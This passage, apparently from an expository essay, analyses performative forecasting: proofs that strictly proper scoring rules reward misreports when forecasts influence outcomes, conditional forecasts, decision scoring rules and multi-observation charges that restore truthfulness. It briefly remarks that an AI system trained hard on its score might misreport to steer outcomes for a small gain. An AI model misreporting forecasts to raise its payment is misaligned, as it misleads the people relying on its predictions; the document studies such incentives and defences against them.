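Like the curvature argument, the proof uses a circle around the centre of the triangle, here of radius r = √6/12, or about 0.204. The point p₁ is a point on this circle where G is largest. Under the quadratic rule, G is the same everywhere on the circle, so we can take p₁ to be 50%, 25% and 25%. Every distribution on the circle gives each outcome a probability between one sixth and one half, so the proof doesn't rely on extreme probabilities.

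Then G is at most G(p₁) everywhere inside the circle, and the level curve through p₁ encloses the circle and touches it at p₁. Let n be the unit vector in the direction of the forecaster's stake at p₁, which points straight out of the circle, and let t be a unit vector at right angles to n.

Lemma 10 follows the level curve from p₁ for a short length l, to a point q. It shows that the direction of the stake hardly changes on the way. At every point of the curve, the stake is at right angles to a *supporting line*, a straight line that touches the curve without entering the region it encloses. Because that region contains the circle, no supporting line can cut through the circle either. The most the curve can do is run straight along the tangent at p₁ for the whole length l and then turn until its supporting line just grazes the circle. This turn is an angle θ with

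tan(θ/2) = l/r,

so the stake turns by at most 2l/r radians between p₁ and q.

The lemma uses supporting lines instead of derivatives, so unlike the curvature argument, it also covers bowls with creases. The level curve may have corners, but not at p₁, because only one straight line through p₁ stays out of the circle.

The proof then sets tan θ = L/4 and l = θr/2, which limits the turn to θ. With L = 1, the stretch is about 0.025 long and the stake turns by at most 14 degrees. Under the quadratic rule, the level curve is the circle itself and the stake turns by 7 degrees.

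### A response that rewards sideways misreports

Let 2ε be the sideways distance from p₁ to q. The proof places the truthful report p₀ a short distance inside the circle,

p₀ = p₁ − εL·n,

and defines the response as

f(p) = p₀ + L·min(|t·(p − p₀)|, 2ε)·n.

Moving the report sideways in either direction pushes the real distribution outward along n, where G is higher. The push stops growing once the report has moved 2ε sideways, which keeps the distribution inside the triangle. This response has influence bound L.

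In the election, p₀ is 49.0%, 25.5% and 25.5% for A, B and C. Voters rally to A whenever B or C seems to be ahead of the other. Each percentage point of gap between B's and C's printed chances adds about 0.58 points to A's real chance, up to about two points.

The only truthful report is p₀. The real distribution never moves sideways from p₀, so a truthful report, which has to match it, can't be to one side of p₀ either. If the report isn't to one side, the real distribution is p₀, so the truthful report must be p₀ too. This holds even if L is above 1, so the forecaster doesn't misreport because there is no truthful report or because there are several to choose from.

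### Comparing the scores

The proof next shows that no nearly accurate report has an expected payment above G(p₁). Suppose a report p has an inaccuracy of at most ε. The real distribution never moves sideways, so the sideways distance from p₀ to p is also at most ε. The real distribution therefore moves outward by at most εL, which takes it no further than p₁. Because the rule is proper, the forecaster's expected payment is at most G(f(p)). This is at most G(p₁), because f(p) lies between p₀ and p₁, and G doesn't exceed G(p₁) anywhere on that segment, which lies within the circle.

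If the forecaster reports q, whose sideways distance is 2ε, the real distribution moves outward by 2εL and ends up εL beyond p₁. The expected payment is the height, over this distribution, of the plane that touches the bowl at q. Over q, the plane's height is G(q), which equals G(p₁) because q and p₁ are on the same level curve. The plane has this height along the supporting line through q at right angles to the stake, and it is higher on the outer side of that line.

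The point q is a sideways distance of 2ε from the ray that leaves p₁ in direction n. Over that distance the supporting line can rise by at most 2ε·tan θ, or εL/2, so it crosses the ray at most εL/2 beyond p₁. The real distribution is εL beyond p₁, so it lies on the outer side of the line. Reporting q therefore scores more than G(p₁), and more than any nearly accurate report.

The table gives the results for the election. Here ε is about 0.0125 and G(p₁) is 0.375:

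| Report (A, B, C) | Resulting chances | Inaccuracy | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49.0%, 25.5%, 25.5% (truthful) | 49.0%, 25.5%, 25.5% | 0 | 0.3701 |
| 50.0%, 25.9%, 24.1% | 50.0%, 25.0%, 25.0% | 0.0125 | 0.3748 |
| 49.9%, 26.8%, 23.3% (q) | 51.0%, 24.5%, 24.5% | 0.0286 | 0.3794 |
| 51.0%, 26.3%, 22.7% | 51.0%, 24.5%, 24.5% | 0.0249 | 0.3796 |

The second report has the highest payment of any report with an inaccuracy of at most ε. The last has the highest payment overall, so q isn't quite optimal. But the proof only needs q to have a higher payment than every nearly accurate report, since that shows that all optimal reports are inaccurate.

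By the same steps, every optimal report is more than ε away from p₀. A report within ε of p₀ has a sideways distance of at most ε, so its payment is also at most G(p₁). The principal therefore can't get the forecaster to report arbitrarily close to p₀, the only truthful report, even when L is small.

### How large is the unavoidable error?

The sideways distance from p₁ to q depends on the scoring rule, but Lemma 10 shows that it is always between l(1 − θ) and l. A value of ε that works against every rule is therefore

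ε = l(1 − θ)/2.

For small L, θ is about L/4 and l is about Lr/8, so ε is about Lr/16. This equals (√6/192)·L, or roughly 0.0128L.

The quadratic rule limits the error to 0.816L with three outcomes. The smallest worst-case error that a principal can achieve must lie between these two figures:

| Influence bound L | Minimum from Theorem 7 | Limit under the quadratic rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0012 | 0.082 |
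| 0.2 | 0.0024 | 0.163 |
| 0.5 | 0.0056 | 0.408 |
| 1 | 0.0094 | 0.816 |

The best worst-case error is therefore proportional to L when L is small, but we know the constant only to within a factor of 64. Above L = 2, the proven minimum stays at about 0.0127, because the proof reuses the response for L = 2.

With L = 0.2, the minimum of 0.0024 corresponds to moving only 0.17 percentage points of probability from one outcome to another, an error few readers of an election forecast would mind. The quadratic rule's limit corresponds to moving 11.5 points, which they would certainly mind. The theorem therefore doesn't show that forecasts over three outcomes must be badly wrong, but it does show that the principal can't eliminate the error by choosing a better rule and that errors don't shrink faster than the forecaster's influence does.

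Oesterheld and colleagues write that some of their bounds could probably be improved, and two small changes to the proof quadruple the constant in this one. First, the supporting line only has to cross the ray before the real distribution, which lies εL beyond p₁, but the proof makes it cross within half that distance. Letting tan θ approach L/2 instead of L/4 roughly doubles ε. Second, the proof uses a circle with half the largest possible radius, but for small L the rest of the construction needs very little space, so the circle can be nearly twice as large. Together these changes raise the minimum to about 0.051L and reduce the gap from a factor of 64 to a factor of 16.

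By contrast, better analysis can't lower the limit for the quadratic rule, so a lower worst-case error would require a different rule. Suppose L is 0.2 and the truthful forecast is 83.3% for A and 8.3% each for B and C. Suppose also that A's real chance moves a fifth as far as its reported chance, with B and C sharing the difference equally. The forecaster does best by reporting that A is certain to win, although A's real chance is then 86.7%. The inaccuracy is 0.163, exactly the limit, and similar examples exist for any L up to one half.

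No sharper constant seems to have appeared by 2026. The later impossibility theorem by Boeken and colleagues concerns exact truthfulness under unrestricted influence and doesn't quantify the error.

### More than three outcomes

Oesterheld and colleagues state Theorem 7 for exactly three outcomes. A short argument that isn't in their paper extends the theorem to any larger number.

Suppose the election has ten candidates, and consider only the forecasts that give seven of them no chance. On these forecasts, any strictly proper rule for ten outcomes is also strictly proper for the remaining three, because the truth still scores strictly higher than every other report. The proof therefore gives a response f for those three candidates. We can apply the same formula to all ten-candidate reports by setting the entries of p₀, n and t to zero for the other seven. The real distribution then always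 gives those seven no chance, whatever the forecaster reports.

With more outcomes, the forecaster has many more reports to choose from, but none of the new ones is both nearly accurate and better paid than q. A report with inaccuracy at most ε still has a sideways distance of at most ε and still pays at most G(p₁), while reporting q pays as much as before. The minimum error is therefore the same for ten outcomes as for three. The quadratic rule's limit stays below L for any number of outcomes, so the best worst-case error remains proportional to L for small L.

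If the payments are bounded, the argument still works when each of the seven candidates who can't win is given a tiny chance instead. The score for reporting q is strictly higher than G(p₁), so a small enough change in the probabilities leaves it higher and only makes ε slightly smaller.

### What the theorem leaves open

Theorem 7 is about the worst case. It says that each rule fails badly enough for at least one response, and doesn't say how common such responses are. The response in the proof may look artificial, since it has a kink at p₀ and levels off at a sideways distance of 2ε. But neither feature is necessary when L is at most one quarter. In that case, the straight-line response

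f(p) = p₀ + L·(t·(p − p₀))·n

stays inside the triangle and defeats the rule in the same way, provided we choose t to point towards q. The voters' response in the previous section had this form. A principal therefore can't escape the theorem by assuming that people respond smoothly, or even linearly.

The impossibility theorem may not apply if she knows more than L. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that precise models of the response could lead to stronger results. One example is the stretched quadratic rule, which works if voters react only to the split between B and C. It is an open question how much a rougher idea of the response would help.

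The theorem also assumes that the forecaster finds the report with the highest expected payment, however small the advantage. In the construction with L = 0.2 and the quadratic rule, the forecaster expects 0.3752 for reporting q and 0.3748 for reporting the truth. For small L, this advantage shrinks with the square of L, while the error shrinks in proportion to L. A human forecaster might not bother to misreport for so little, but an AI system trained hard on its score might. A principal who raised all the payments to encourage careful work would also raise the reward for misreporting.

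Choosing the rule by lottery doesn't obviously help. If the principal draws the rule after seeing the report, the forecaster maximizes the average payment over the possible rules. An average of strictly proper rules is itself strictly proper, so the theorem applies. If she announces the rule before the forecaster reports, the theorem shows that each rule has a bad response, but not that any one response is bad for most rules. It therefore doesn't settle whether a lottery could lower the average error.

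The impossibility arises when the principal wants the whole distribution from one report. If she needs the probability of only one event, she can avoid the problem by asking only for that probability. For example, if the newspaper asks for and prints only A's chance of winning, the forecast has two outcomes, and the exponential rule works given a bound on how strongly A's real chance responds to the printed chance.

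The proof concerns one forecaster, whose payment depends only on its own report and the single outcome that follows. Theorem 7 therefore doesn't cover the scheme in *Joint Scoring Rules*, where competing forecasters' payments also depend on one another's reports. It also doesn't cover cases where a principal observes many outcomes after the same forecast, or asks for a separate forecast for each way people might respond.

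## Does asking for conditional forecasts solve the problem?

The principal can also ask for a *conditional forecast*, which gives a separate distribution over the outcomes for each way people could respond. A forecast of infections, for instance, changes the number of infections because officials act on it. If the principal can observe what the officials do, she can ask for the probability of a large wave if they impose social distancing and the probability if they don't. Boeken and colleagues give the example of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which projects global temperatures separately for several scenarios of air pollution.

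In the Covid example from the first section, no single probability of a wave could be true, because officials imposed distancing whenever the forecast was above one half. A true conditional forecast would give a 100% chance of a wave without distancing and a 0% chance with it. The officials respond by imposing distancing, which prevents the wave. If they had ignored the forecast, a wave would have followed, so both probabilities are correct. The forecast still affects what the officials do, but it doesn't affect either of the probabilities it reports.

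### What the response has to capture

Boeken and colleagues call the outcome *forecast-invariant* given the response A if, for each value of A, the outcome's distribution is the same whatever the forecaster reports. In that case, exactly one conditional forecast is correct.

Their Theorem 1 describes when we can rely on this. It uses a diagram of the variables, including the forecast, the response and the outcome, with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. A correct conditional forecast exists for every possible mechanism with that diagram if and only if A blocks every connection between the forecast and the outcome (d-separation). If A leaves a path unblocked, the proof places a Covid-like reversal on that path, so that the outcome always contradicts the forecast.

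Suppose people who read that a wave is certain without official distancing choose to stay at home. The chance of a wave without official distancing then falls, perhaps to 60%, so the conditional forecast again affects the outcome it predicts. If people's response varies continuously with the forecast, Brouwer's theorem still guarantees that a true forecast exists, but the old incentive to misreport returns. Conditioning on the officials' decision may still help by reducing the forecast's influence on the outcome.

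A hidden common cause of the response and the outcome can be just as harmful. Suppose distancing is the only way the forecast can affect infections, but officials also see confidential hospital data, which are good half the time and bad half the time. Without distancing, the chance of a wave is 20% after good data and 80% after bad data. Now consider the forecast for the case without distancing:

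- If it is above 40%, the worried officials hold off only when the hospital data are good. The chance of a wave in the cases without distancing is then 20%.
- If it is 40% or lower, they never impose distancing, and the chance is 50%.

No forecast for this case is true, even though only the officials react to it, because the forecast changes which cases end up without distancing. Boeken and colleagues exclude common causes of the response and the outcome, like the one here, from their main analysis.

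The principal can fix both failures by also conditioning on things like how much people travel or what the hospital data showed, provided she can observe them. But each yes-or-no condition doubles the number of distributions, so ten conditions require 1,024, most of which will never be tested.

Conditional forecasts are also of little use when people's response to the forecast nearly settles the outcome. In the election between A, B and C, voters respond by voting, and their votes decide who wins, so a forecast conditional on the votes would be accurate but useless. The same problem arises with a bank run, because the run consists of depositors' responses. The method suits cases where someone makes a visible decision and its results come later.

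### True for the option taken, false for the others

After the decision, the principal sees the outcome of only one response. Boeken and colleagues therefore distinguish two kinds of correctness. A conditional forecast is *observationally correct* if it is true for every response that has some chance of happening after the report. It is *counterfactually correct* if it is true for the responses that have no chance of happening after the report. The forecast helps determine which responses have no chance.

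This gives the forecaster a new way to gain from misreporting, which Othman and Sandholm pointed out in *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (2010). Their example, which Boeken and colleagues adapt, can be retold with a company that must choose between solar and wind energy, a case from *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014). Solar has a 50% chance of making a profit and wind has a 25% chance. The company invests in whichever has the higher reported chance and pays the forecaster by the Brier score.

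If the forecaster reports the truth, the company chooses solar. The expected Brier score of a true forecast is minus the variance of the outcome, or −0.25 for solar. If the forecaster instead reports 20% for solar and 25% for wind, the company chooses wind, and the expected score rises to about −0.19. The wind forecast is true, and the solar forecast, though 30 points too low, is never tested because the company doesn't choose solar.

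In the earlier examples with a strictly proper rule, every misreport made the forecast less accurate, but here the forecaster steers the company without losing any accuracy. A principal who checked many such forecasts against the results would find an excellent record, even though following them had halved her chance of a profit each time.

The same problem affects *decision markets*, which Robin Hanson proposed in 1999. Traders bet on the results of each option, and the organiser cancels bets on the options not taken. The market pays traders for improving on the previous forecast. Chen and colleagues describe a trader who arrives when the market gives solar a two-thirds chance of profit and wind a two-fifths chance. The trader agrees about wind but thinks that solar has only a one-third chance. If the trader corrects only the solar forecast, the company chooses wind and the trader earns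 nothing, because the wind forecast hasn't changed. If the trader also claims that wind can't make a profit, the company chooses solar and the trader expects to earn 2/9 for the correction.

### When even the forecast for the option taken is false

In the example of solar and wind, the forecast is false only for the option that the company rejects, but this depends on how the company decides. Suppose it favours solar and will switch to wind only if the forecast gives solar at most 40% and wind at least 40%. A truthful report still leads to solar and an expected score of −0.25. But if the forecaster reports 40% for both, the company chooses wind, and the expected score is −0.21. The company then acts on a forecast that overstates wind's chance by 15 points.

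Theorem 2 of Boeken and colleagues generalises this example. For a strictly proper rule, the condition from the second section is that a false report F has a higher expected score when the true distribution is P₁ than a truthful report has when the true distribution is P₀.

To prove the theorem, let one response lead to P₁ and every other response lead to P₀. Suppose that the decision maker takes the first response if and only if the forecaster reports exactly F for it. Since F is false, a forecaster whose forecast is true for the response taken must see one of the other responses taken, and gets a score of S(P₀, P₀). Reporting F gets a higher score, S(F, P₁). The highest-scoring forecast is therefore false even for the response that the decision maker takes.

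The condition is easy to meet. Under the quadratic rule, we can take any two distributions that differ in predictability, let P₁ be the more predictable one, and choose F very close to P₁. The exponential rule also fails if we let P₁ be the distribution that makes the event more likely.

Theorem 2 requires only two outcomes, profit and no profit, but its proof relies on a decision maker who reacts abruptly to one particular report, and it rules out only a guarantee of exact truthfulness. Theorem 7 of Oesterheld and colleagues requires three outcomes, but it holds even when people respond smoothly and weakly, and it shows that the error can't be made arbitrarily small. Neither theorem implies the other. Theorem 2 doesn't contradict the exponential rule's guarantee for two outcomes, because that guarantee assumes a bound on influence.

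However, an influence bound often describes a decision poorly. A company that invests in solar or wind, whichever looks better, will switch completely when one reported chance of profit passes the other. The forecast's influence on the company's overall chance of profit then has no finite bound, even though the forecast doesn't affect the chance of profit from either option.

### Paying the forecaster in the principal's utility

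One way to stop the forecaster steering the company towards a predictable option is to pay it an amount equal to the company's utility, which Boeken and colleagues call the *utility score*. If the company's utility is 1 when it makes a profit and 0 otherwise, the forecaster expects a payment of 0.5 when the company chooses solar and 0.25 when it chooses wind, so the forecaster has no reason to steer the company away from solar. By their Theorem 3, this score is proper when the outcome is forecast-invariant given the option and the company always takes the option that looks best.

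But the utility score isn't strictly proper. A forecaster that reports 90% for solar and 10% for wind also leads the company to choose solar, so it gets the same score as it would for reporting the truth.

Oesterheld and Conitzer show in *Decision Scoring Rules* how to reward accuracy as well. The principal sells the forecaster shares in her project, including fractions of a share, at a rising price. Suppose each share pays 1 if the project makes a profit, and the price starts at zero and rises steadily by 0.5 per share sold. The forecaster buys until the price equals the probability it assigns to a profit, so the principal can infer that probability from the number of shares bought. A forecaster that thinks the chance is 50% buys one share.

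For two outcomes, this is the Brier score plus a bonus of 1 for a profit. If x is the chance of a profit, the expected payment for a truthful report about the chosen option is x². The expected payment is 0.25 for solar and about 0.06 for wind, so the forecaster recommends solar and reports its chance of a profit exactly. The exponential rule would also work, because it gives the forecaster a positive stake in the event at every report. That stake was dangerous in the bank example because it gave the system a reason to cause a run, but here the forecaster and the company both want a profit.

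Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that if a proper scoring rule never gives the forecaster a reason to recommend a worse option, it can strictly reward honesty only about the recommended option's expected utility. That is enough to strictly reward an honest forecast of the whole distribution when there are two outcomes, because the expected utility then determines the probabilities, but not when there are three.

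To see why, let a loss be worth 0, breaking even 0.5 and a profit 1. Suppose solar has a 45% chance of a loss, 10% of breaking even and 45% of a profit, and wind has chances of 25%, 50% and 25%. Both have an expected utility of 0.5. If a rule paid more for a truthful forecast of solar, the forecaster would still recommend solar even if wind were very slightly better. A proper rule must therefore pay the same for both. In terms of the bowl, the level curves of G have to be straight lines, each joining distributions with the same expected utility. All the distributions on such a line share a tangent plane, so the forecaster loses nothing by reporting one of them when another is true.

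So a principal who wants the best recommendation every time needs perfectly straight level curves, even though sharply bent ones limit misreporting. The missing information may not matter to a company that cares only about expected utility, but it would matter a great deal to a bank considering a loan, because the chance of a loss is 45% for solar and 25% for wind.

The principal can pay in shares without knowing any probabilities, but she must be able to measure her utility and give up some of it. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that the forecaster must never gain when the project goes badly, which rules out betting against it. They also find that, with several experts, strictly proper rules generally pay even those whose information turns out to be worthless to the principal.

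### Adding a small reward for accuracy

Boeken and colleagues recover the full distribution for the option taken by assuming that the options aren't too close in value. Scale the utility U and a strictly proper scoring rule S so that both lie between 0 and 1. If the expected utilities of any two options differ by more than Δ, their Theorem 4 recommends paying

U + Δ·S,

where S scores only the forecast for the option taken. The accuracy term can change the payment by at most Δ, so it can never make up for choosing a worse option. Once the forecaster has settled on the best option, its only remaining way to raise the payment is to report that option's distribution truthfully.

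Suppose solar now has a 30% chance of a loss, a 30% chance of breaking even and a 40% chance of a profit, while wind is certain to break even. Their expected utilities are 0.55 and 0.5. Rescale the quadratic rule to run from 0 to 1, and give it two different weights:

| Weight on accuracy | Expected payment, solar | Expected payment, wind |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.577 | 0.540 |
| 0.20 | 0.684 | 0.700 |

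The smaller weight is below the gap of 0.05, so the forecaster recommends solar. With the larger weight, it recommends wind because wind's outcome is easy to predict.

This doesn't contradict Oesterheld and Conitzer's result, because their result has to cover options that are almost equally good, which the gap excludes. But the principal must know that the options differ substantially without knowing which is better. Boeken and colleagues suggest this could be true of a risky operation or a bold marketing campaign. I doubt it is often true when there are many options, since the best two are then likely to be close.

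The gap matters less than the theorem suggests. In the second row of the table, the forecaster recommends the wrong option but still reports the true distribution for it. Unless its favourite option is so bad that no report could make the others look worse, the forecaster can get the company to choose it by understating the alternatives, so it has no reason to lie about the favourite itself. The forecaster also never gains by giving up more expected utility than the weight on the accuracy term. A principal who knows nothing about the gap can therefore choose a weight of 0.04 and get a true distribution over all three outcomes, for an option whose expected utility is at most 0.04 below the best.

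The drawback is that the incentive to report truthfully is weak. With a weight of 0.04, a forecaster that shifts ten percentage points of probability from a loss to a profit in its report on solar lowers its expected payment by only 0.0004. If its pay differed by a million dollars between a loss and a profit, this misreport would cost it $400. The principal can strengthen the incentive by scaling up all payments, but then she gives away more of her project.

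This method also doesn't give reliable forecasts for the options that the company rejects. Following Othman and Sandholm, Boeken and colleagues show that when the decision maker always takes the option that looks best, no proper scoring rule can strictly reward truthful forecasts about the others. The argument also fails if she decides differently, such as by requiring at least a 40% chance before she switches. The forecaster may then have to exaggerate an option's prospects to get her to choose it.

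### Choosing at random

To get truthful forecasts for every option, the principal has to give every option a chance of being chosen. Chen and colleagues have the principal choose at random, with probabilities that may depend on the forecast but are never zero. They then divide the forecaster's score by the probability of the chosen option. If the company had a 10% chance of choosing wind and does choose it, the score for the wind forecast is multiplied by ten.

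The two factors cancel. The forecast for wind counts ten times as much but only a tenth of the time, so its expected contribution is the same as if the company had been certain to choose wind. The same holds for solar. The forecaster's total expected score is therefore

S(p₁, q₁) + S(p₂, q₂) + …,

where pₐ is the report for option a and qₐ is its true distribution. The probabilities of choosing each option have disappeared from the formula, so the forecaster gains nothing by steering the company. Each term is highest when the report is true.

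Truthfully reporting 50% for solar and 25% for wind now has an expected score of about −0.44. Reporting 20% and 25%, which scored better than the truth when the company always took the option that looked best, now has an expected score of −0.53. Reporting 40% for both has an expected score of −0.47.

Chen and colleagues compare the decision maker to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question on each exam. Students will neglect any question that is unlikely to be graded, unless it counts for correspondingly more when it is graded.

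Randomising without this weighting isn't enough. In another example from Boeken and colleagues, the company follows the 40% rule two thirds of the time and otherwise tosses a fair coin. Under the ordinary Brier score, a truthful report scores about −0.24, which is worse than the roughly −0.22 for reporting 40% for both.

Unlike the payment in shares, the weighted score works for any finite number of outcomes, and it gives the forecaster a strict incentive to report the whole distribution truthfully for every option. This is consistent with Theorem 7, because the forecast for each option no longer affects the outcome used to score it. A forecaster has no reason to be accurate about an option that will never be tried, and Chen and colleagues also prove that the decision maker must randomise for the expected score to be independent of how they choose.

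The principal pays for this by sometimes taking an option that she knows to be worse. She can make this rare, but the payments then become more extreme:

| Chance of choosing wind | Company's overall chance of profit | Multiplier on the score for wind |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 47.5% | 10 |
| 1% | 49.75% | 100 |
| 0.1% | 49.975% | 1,000 |

A forecaster that cares only about its average score won't mind the multiplier, but a human expert or a principal with a limited budget might. *Implementing Securities Based Decision Markets with Stochastic Decision Rules* (Wang, 2020) describes an insurance scheme for a market version of this method. The scheme moves the organiser's risk to a third party that is indifferent to risk.

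The forecaster must also believe that the principal will go through with the lottery. If she draws the worse option, she would rather switch to the better one. If the forecaster expects her to switch, it can ignore the accuracy of its report on the worse option. A website that already tests page layouts on random visitors could easily commit to such a lottery, but a government would find it much harder to promise to leave one epidemic in a hundred unchecked in order to score a forecast.

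To compute the weights, the principal must also know the probability of each response. She knows it if she runs the lottery herself, but not if the response comes from the public or from officials she doesn't control. In the second case she has to estimate the weights. Boeken and colleagues prove that the method stays proper if the resulting estimate of the average weighted score is unbiased, meaning correct on average, but they don't know whether such an estimate exists. They propose instead to estimate the divergence from several outcomes of the same forecast, which doesn't require knowing how people choose their response.

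## Can repeated observations of the outcome restore truthfulness?

A forecaster with influence misreports to raise G(f(p)), so the principal would like to penalize it only by the divergence. She can't calculate this penalty because it depends on f(p), which she doesn't know. But she can estimate the penalty if she sees two or more outcomes that follow the same report, and Boeken and colleagues show that an estimate is enough to restore truthfulness.

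Suppose a clinic tells every patient with a certain injury the same chance of recovery, and patients who expect to recover do their exercises more diligently. As in the earlier example of the 80% event, a forecast of 80% is accurate, and each percentage point added to the forecast raises the real chance by 0.2 points. Under the quadratic rule, the forecaster reports 90% and the real chance is 82%.

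Observing more patients doesn't help by itself. If the principal scores the forecast against a thousand patients and pays the average score, the expected payment is the same as for one patient, and the best report is still 90%. For the extra observations to help, the forecaster's payment has to depend on how the outcomes compare with one another.

### Multiplying two errors

Take two patients, and let Y and Y′ be 1 for a patient who recovers and 0 for one who doesn't. If the forecaster reports x, the principal charges it the product of its two errors:

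(Y − x)(Y′ − x).

If the patients recover independently, the expected product of their errors is the product of the expected errors. Each expected error is q − x, where q is the real chance of recovery, so the expected charge is (q − x)².

| Patients who recover | Charge for reporting 80% | Probability | Charge for reporting 90% | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.04 | 64% | 0.01 | 67.2% |
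| One | −0.16 | 32% | −0.09 | 29.5% |
| Neither | 0.64 | 4% | 0.81 | 3.2% |
| Average charge | 0 | | 0.0064 | |

A negative charge is a payment to the forecaster. Reporting 90% still makes recovery more predictable, but the forecaster no longer earns anything for that.

For more than two outcomes, we can write each outcome as a list with a 1 for what happened and a 0 for everything else. The errors are then vectors, and their dot product is

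‖p‖² − p(Y) − p(Y′) + 1[Y = Y′],

where p(Y) is the probability the forecaster gave to Y, and the last term is 1 if the two outcomes match and 0 if they don't. On average, p(Y) and p(Y′) each equal p·f(p), and the outcomes match with probability ‖f(p)‖². The expected charge is therefore

‖p‖² − 2p·f(p) + ‖f(p)‖² = ‖p − f(p)‖².

This is the squared inaccuracy, which is zero at every fixed point and positive everywhere else. So if there is a fixed point, the optimal reports are exactly the truthful ones. This holds for any number of outcomes, and the principal doesn't need a bound on the forecaster's influence.

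In the election between A, B and C, the forecaster overstated B's chance relative to C's because this raised A's. Imagine that the election could take place twice, independently, after the same printed forecast. A truthful report of 50%, 25% and 25% then leads to these charges:

| Winners | Probability | Charge |
|---|---|---|
| A both times | 25% | 0.375 |
| B both times, or C both times | 12.5% | 0.875 |
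| A once | 50% | −0.375 |
| B once and C once | 12.5% | −0.125 |

They average zero. The best report under the quadratic rule, which was 50.7%, 27.7% and 21.6%, now costs the forecaster 0.0018 on average.

### The general theorem

Boeken and colleagues prove the result for conditional forecasts. They define the *performative divergence* as the divergence between the forecast and the distribution that holds after it, averaged over people's responses. Suppose the underlying scoring rule is strictly proper and some forecast is true for every response that can follow it. Then, by their Theorem 5, the forecasts with the lowest performative divergence are exactly the ones with this property. By Corollary 1, the principal can instead charge any unbiased estimate of the divergence, because the forecaster's expected charge stays the same.

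Lemma 1 gives such an estimate for the Brier score. When there is only one response to consider, and a share p̂ of n cases turn out positive, it is

(p̂ − x)² − p̂(1 − p̂)/(n − 1).

The squared difference between the forecast and the observed share is too high by q(1 − q)/n on average, because the observed share fluctuates around the real chance. The last term corrects for this. With two cases, the formula gives the product of errors used above, and with more cases it gives the average product over all pairs.

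If the principal left out the correction, she would bring back the reward for predictable outcomes at 1/n of its former strength. In the clinic, the forecaster would then report as follows:

| Patients observed | Best report without the correction | Real chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 82% |
| 2 | 84.8% | 81.0% |
| 10 | 80.9% | 80.2% |
| 100 | 80.1% | 80.0% |

With the correction, the best report is 80% from two patients onwards.

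Lemma 1 also covers the *energy score*, which applies to outcomes that are points in space and measures errors by the distances between points. Let Z and Z′ be independent draws from the reported distribution. For two observed outcomes, the estimate is

½(E‖Z − Y‖ + E‖Z − Y′‖) − ½‖Y − Y′‖ − ½E‖Z − Z′‖,

where E is the average over Z and Z′. If we again write each outcome as a list with a single 1, any two different outcomes are √2 apart. The average distance from Z to Y is then √2(1 − p(Y)), and the average distance from Z to Z′ is √2(1 − ‖p‖²). Substituting these gives

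(‖p‖² − p(Y) − p(Y′) + 1[Y = Y′])/√2,

which is the charge from the election example divided by √2.

This approach doesn't work for every scoring rule. The expected value of any payment based on n yes-or-no outcomes is a polynomial in q of degree at most n. The squared error has degree two, so two outcomes are enough for an unbiased estimate. The divergence of the logarithmic rule contains q log q, which isn't a polynomial, so no fixed number of outcomes is enough.

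### Why this doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem

Theorem 7 of Oesterheld and colleagues concerns payments based on a single outcome. For a given report, the expected payment is then linear in the real distribution, and the forecaster gains by moving that distribution to where the expected payment is higher.

With two observed outcomes per report, the expected payment is −‖p − f(p)‖², where p is the report and f(p) is the real distribution that results from it. For any given report, this payment is highest, at zero, when the real distribution matches the report, so the forecaster can gain from influencing the outcome only by moving the real distribution closer to its report. With one observed outcome, the expected payment is linear in the real distribution and can't provide this incentive. If all truthful reports earned the same, false reports that give every outcome a positive probability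 would go unpunished.

The curvature comes from the term ‖f(p)‖², the probability that the two outcomes match. *Multi-Observation Elicitation* (Casalaina-Martin, Frongillo and colleagues, 2017) studies how much a second observation helps in eliciting quantities like this one. To elicit the sum of squared probabilities from one observation, a principal must in effect elicit the whole distribution. With two independent observations, she can ask for the sum alone and score the answer against whether the observations match. In the performative case she doesn't have to ask for the sum, because she only needs to see whether the outcomes match.

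### Indifference between truthful reports

The charge makes the forecaster indifferent among truthful reports. If the outcome responds to the forecast as in the bank example, the average charge would be zero for forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90%. The exponential rule gives the forecaster a reason to choose the forecast that ruins the bank. The charge removes that reason but doesn't give the forecaster a reason to avoid that forecast.

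The principal can break the tie by paying a small bonus if the outcome she prefers happens. Suppose she charges the product of errors and pays 0.01 if there is no run. The forecaster's best report is then a 9.5% chance of a run, while the real chance is 9.8%. The bonus gives the forecaster a stake in the outcome again, but the squared error of the best report is never larger than the bonus, so the principal can make the error as small as she likes by shrinking the bonus.

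The same indifference appears when a company uses conditional forecasts to choose between solar and wind. Understating solar's chance of a profit so that the company chooses wind no longer raises the forecaster's score, but it doesn't lower it either, because the forecast for wind is true and nobody tests the one for solar. If the company follows the 40% rule instead, overstating wind's chance by 15 points now lowers the score by 0.0225, so the forecast for the chosen option is true again.

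If the company always takes the option that looks best, it can pay the forecaster the company's utility minus the charge. A truthful report leads to the best option and has an expected charge of zero, so it maximises both parts of the payment. This works however heavily the company weights the charge. Unlike adding an ordinary scoring rule, it doesn't require a known gap in value between the options.

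Under Theorem 5, the charge works even if the forecast influences the outcome in ways that don't go through the response, as long as a true conditional forecast exists. For example, people may stay at home after reading a forecast, whatever the officials decide. But the principal needs at least two outcomes for each response she wants to score. She can charge nothing for a response that occurs only once. If the cases are independent, the expected charge is still zero for a true forecast and positive for one that is false for at least one response that can occur.

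### How much noise matters

Corollary 1 holds however noisy the estimate is, because a forecaster that maximises its expected payment compares only averages, and the average charge for each report is exactly its divergence. But with two patients, the charge for a truthful report of 80% has a standard deviation of 0.16, which is 25 times the expected cost of reporting 90%. The standard deviation falls to 0.024 with ten patients and 0.0023 with a hundred.

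This noise in the charge is smaller when the outcome is more predictable, so a risk-averse forecaster again gains something from making the outcome predictable. If the forecaster would give up half a unit of expected payment to reduce the variance by one unit, then with two patients it reports about 81.3% when the real chance is 80.3%. Observing more patients shrinks this error quickly, but scaling up the payments increases it.

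Boeken and colleagues also tested the estimates on simulated data, in which the decision maker followed the 40% rule two thirds of the time and otherwise chose at random. They compared the true forecast of 50% and 25% with a false forecast of 70% and 45%, using between 2 and 46 outcomes. The true forecast has a divergence of zero and the false one 0.04. They report that the uncorrected estimate was biased in small samples but approached the right value in larger ones, and that the corrected estimate was unbiased. An estimated version of Chen and colleagues' weighted score was also biased in small samples.

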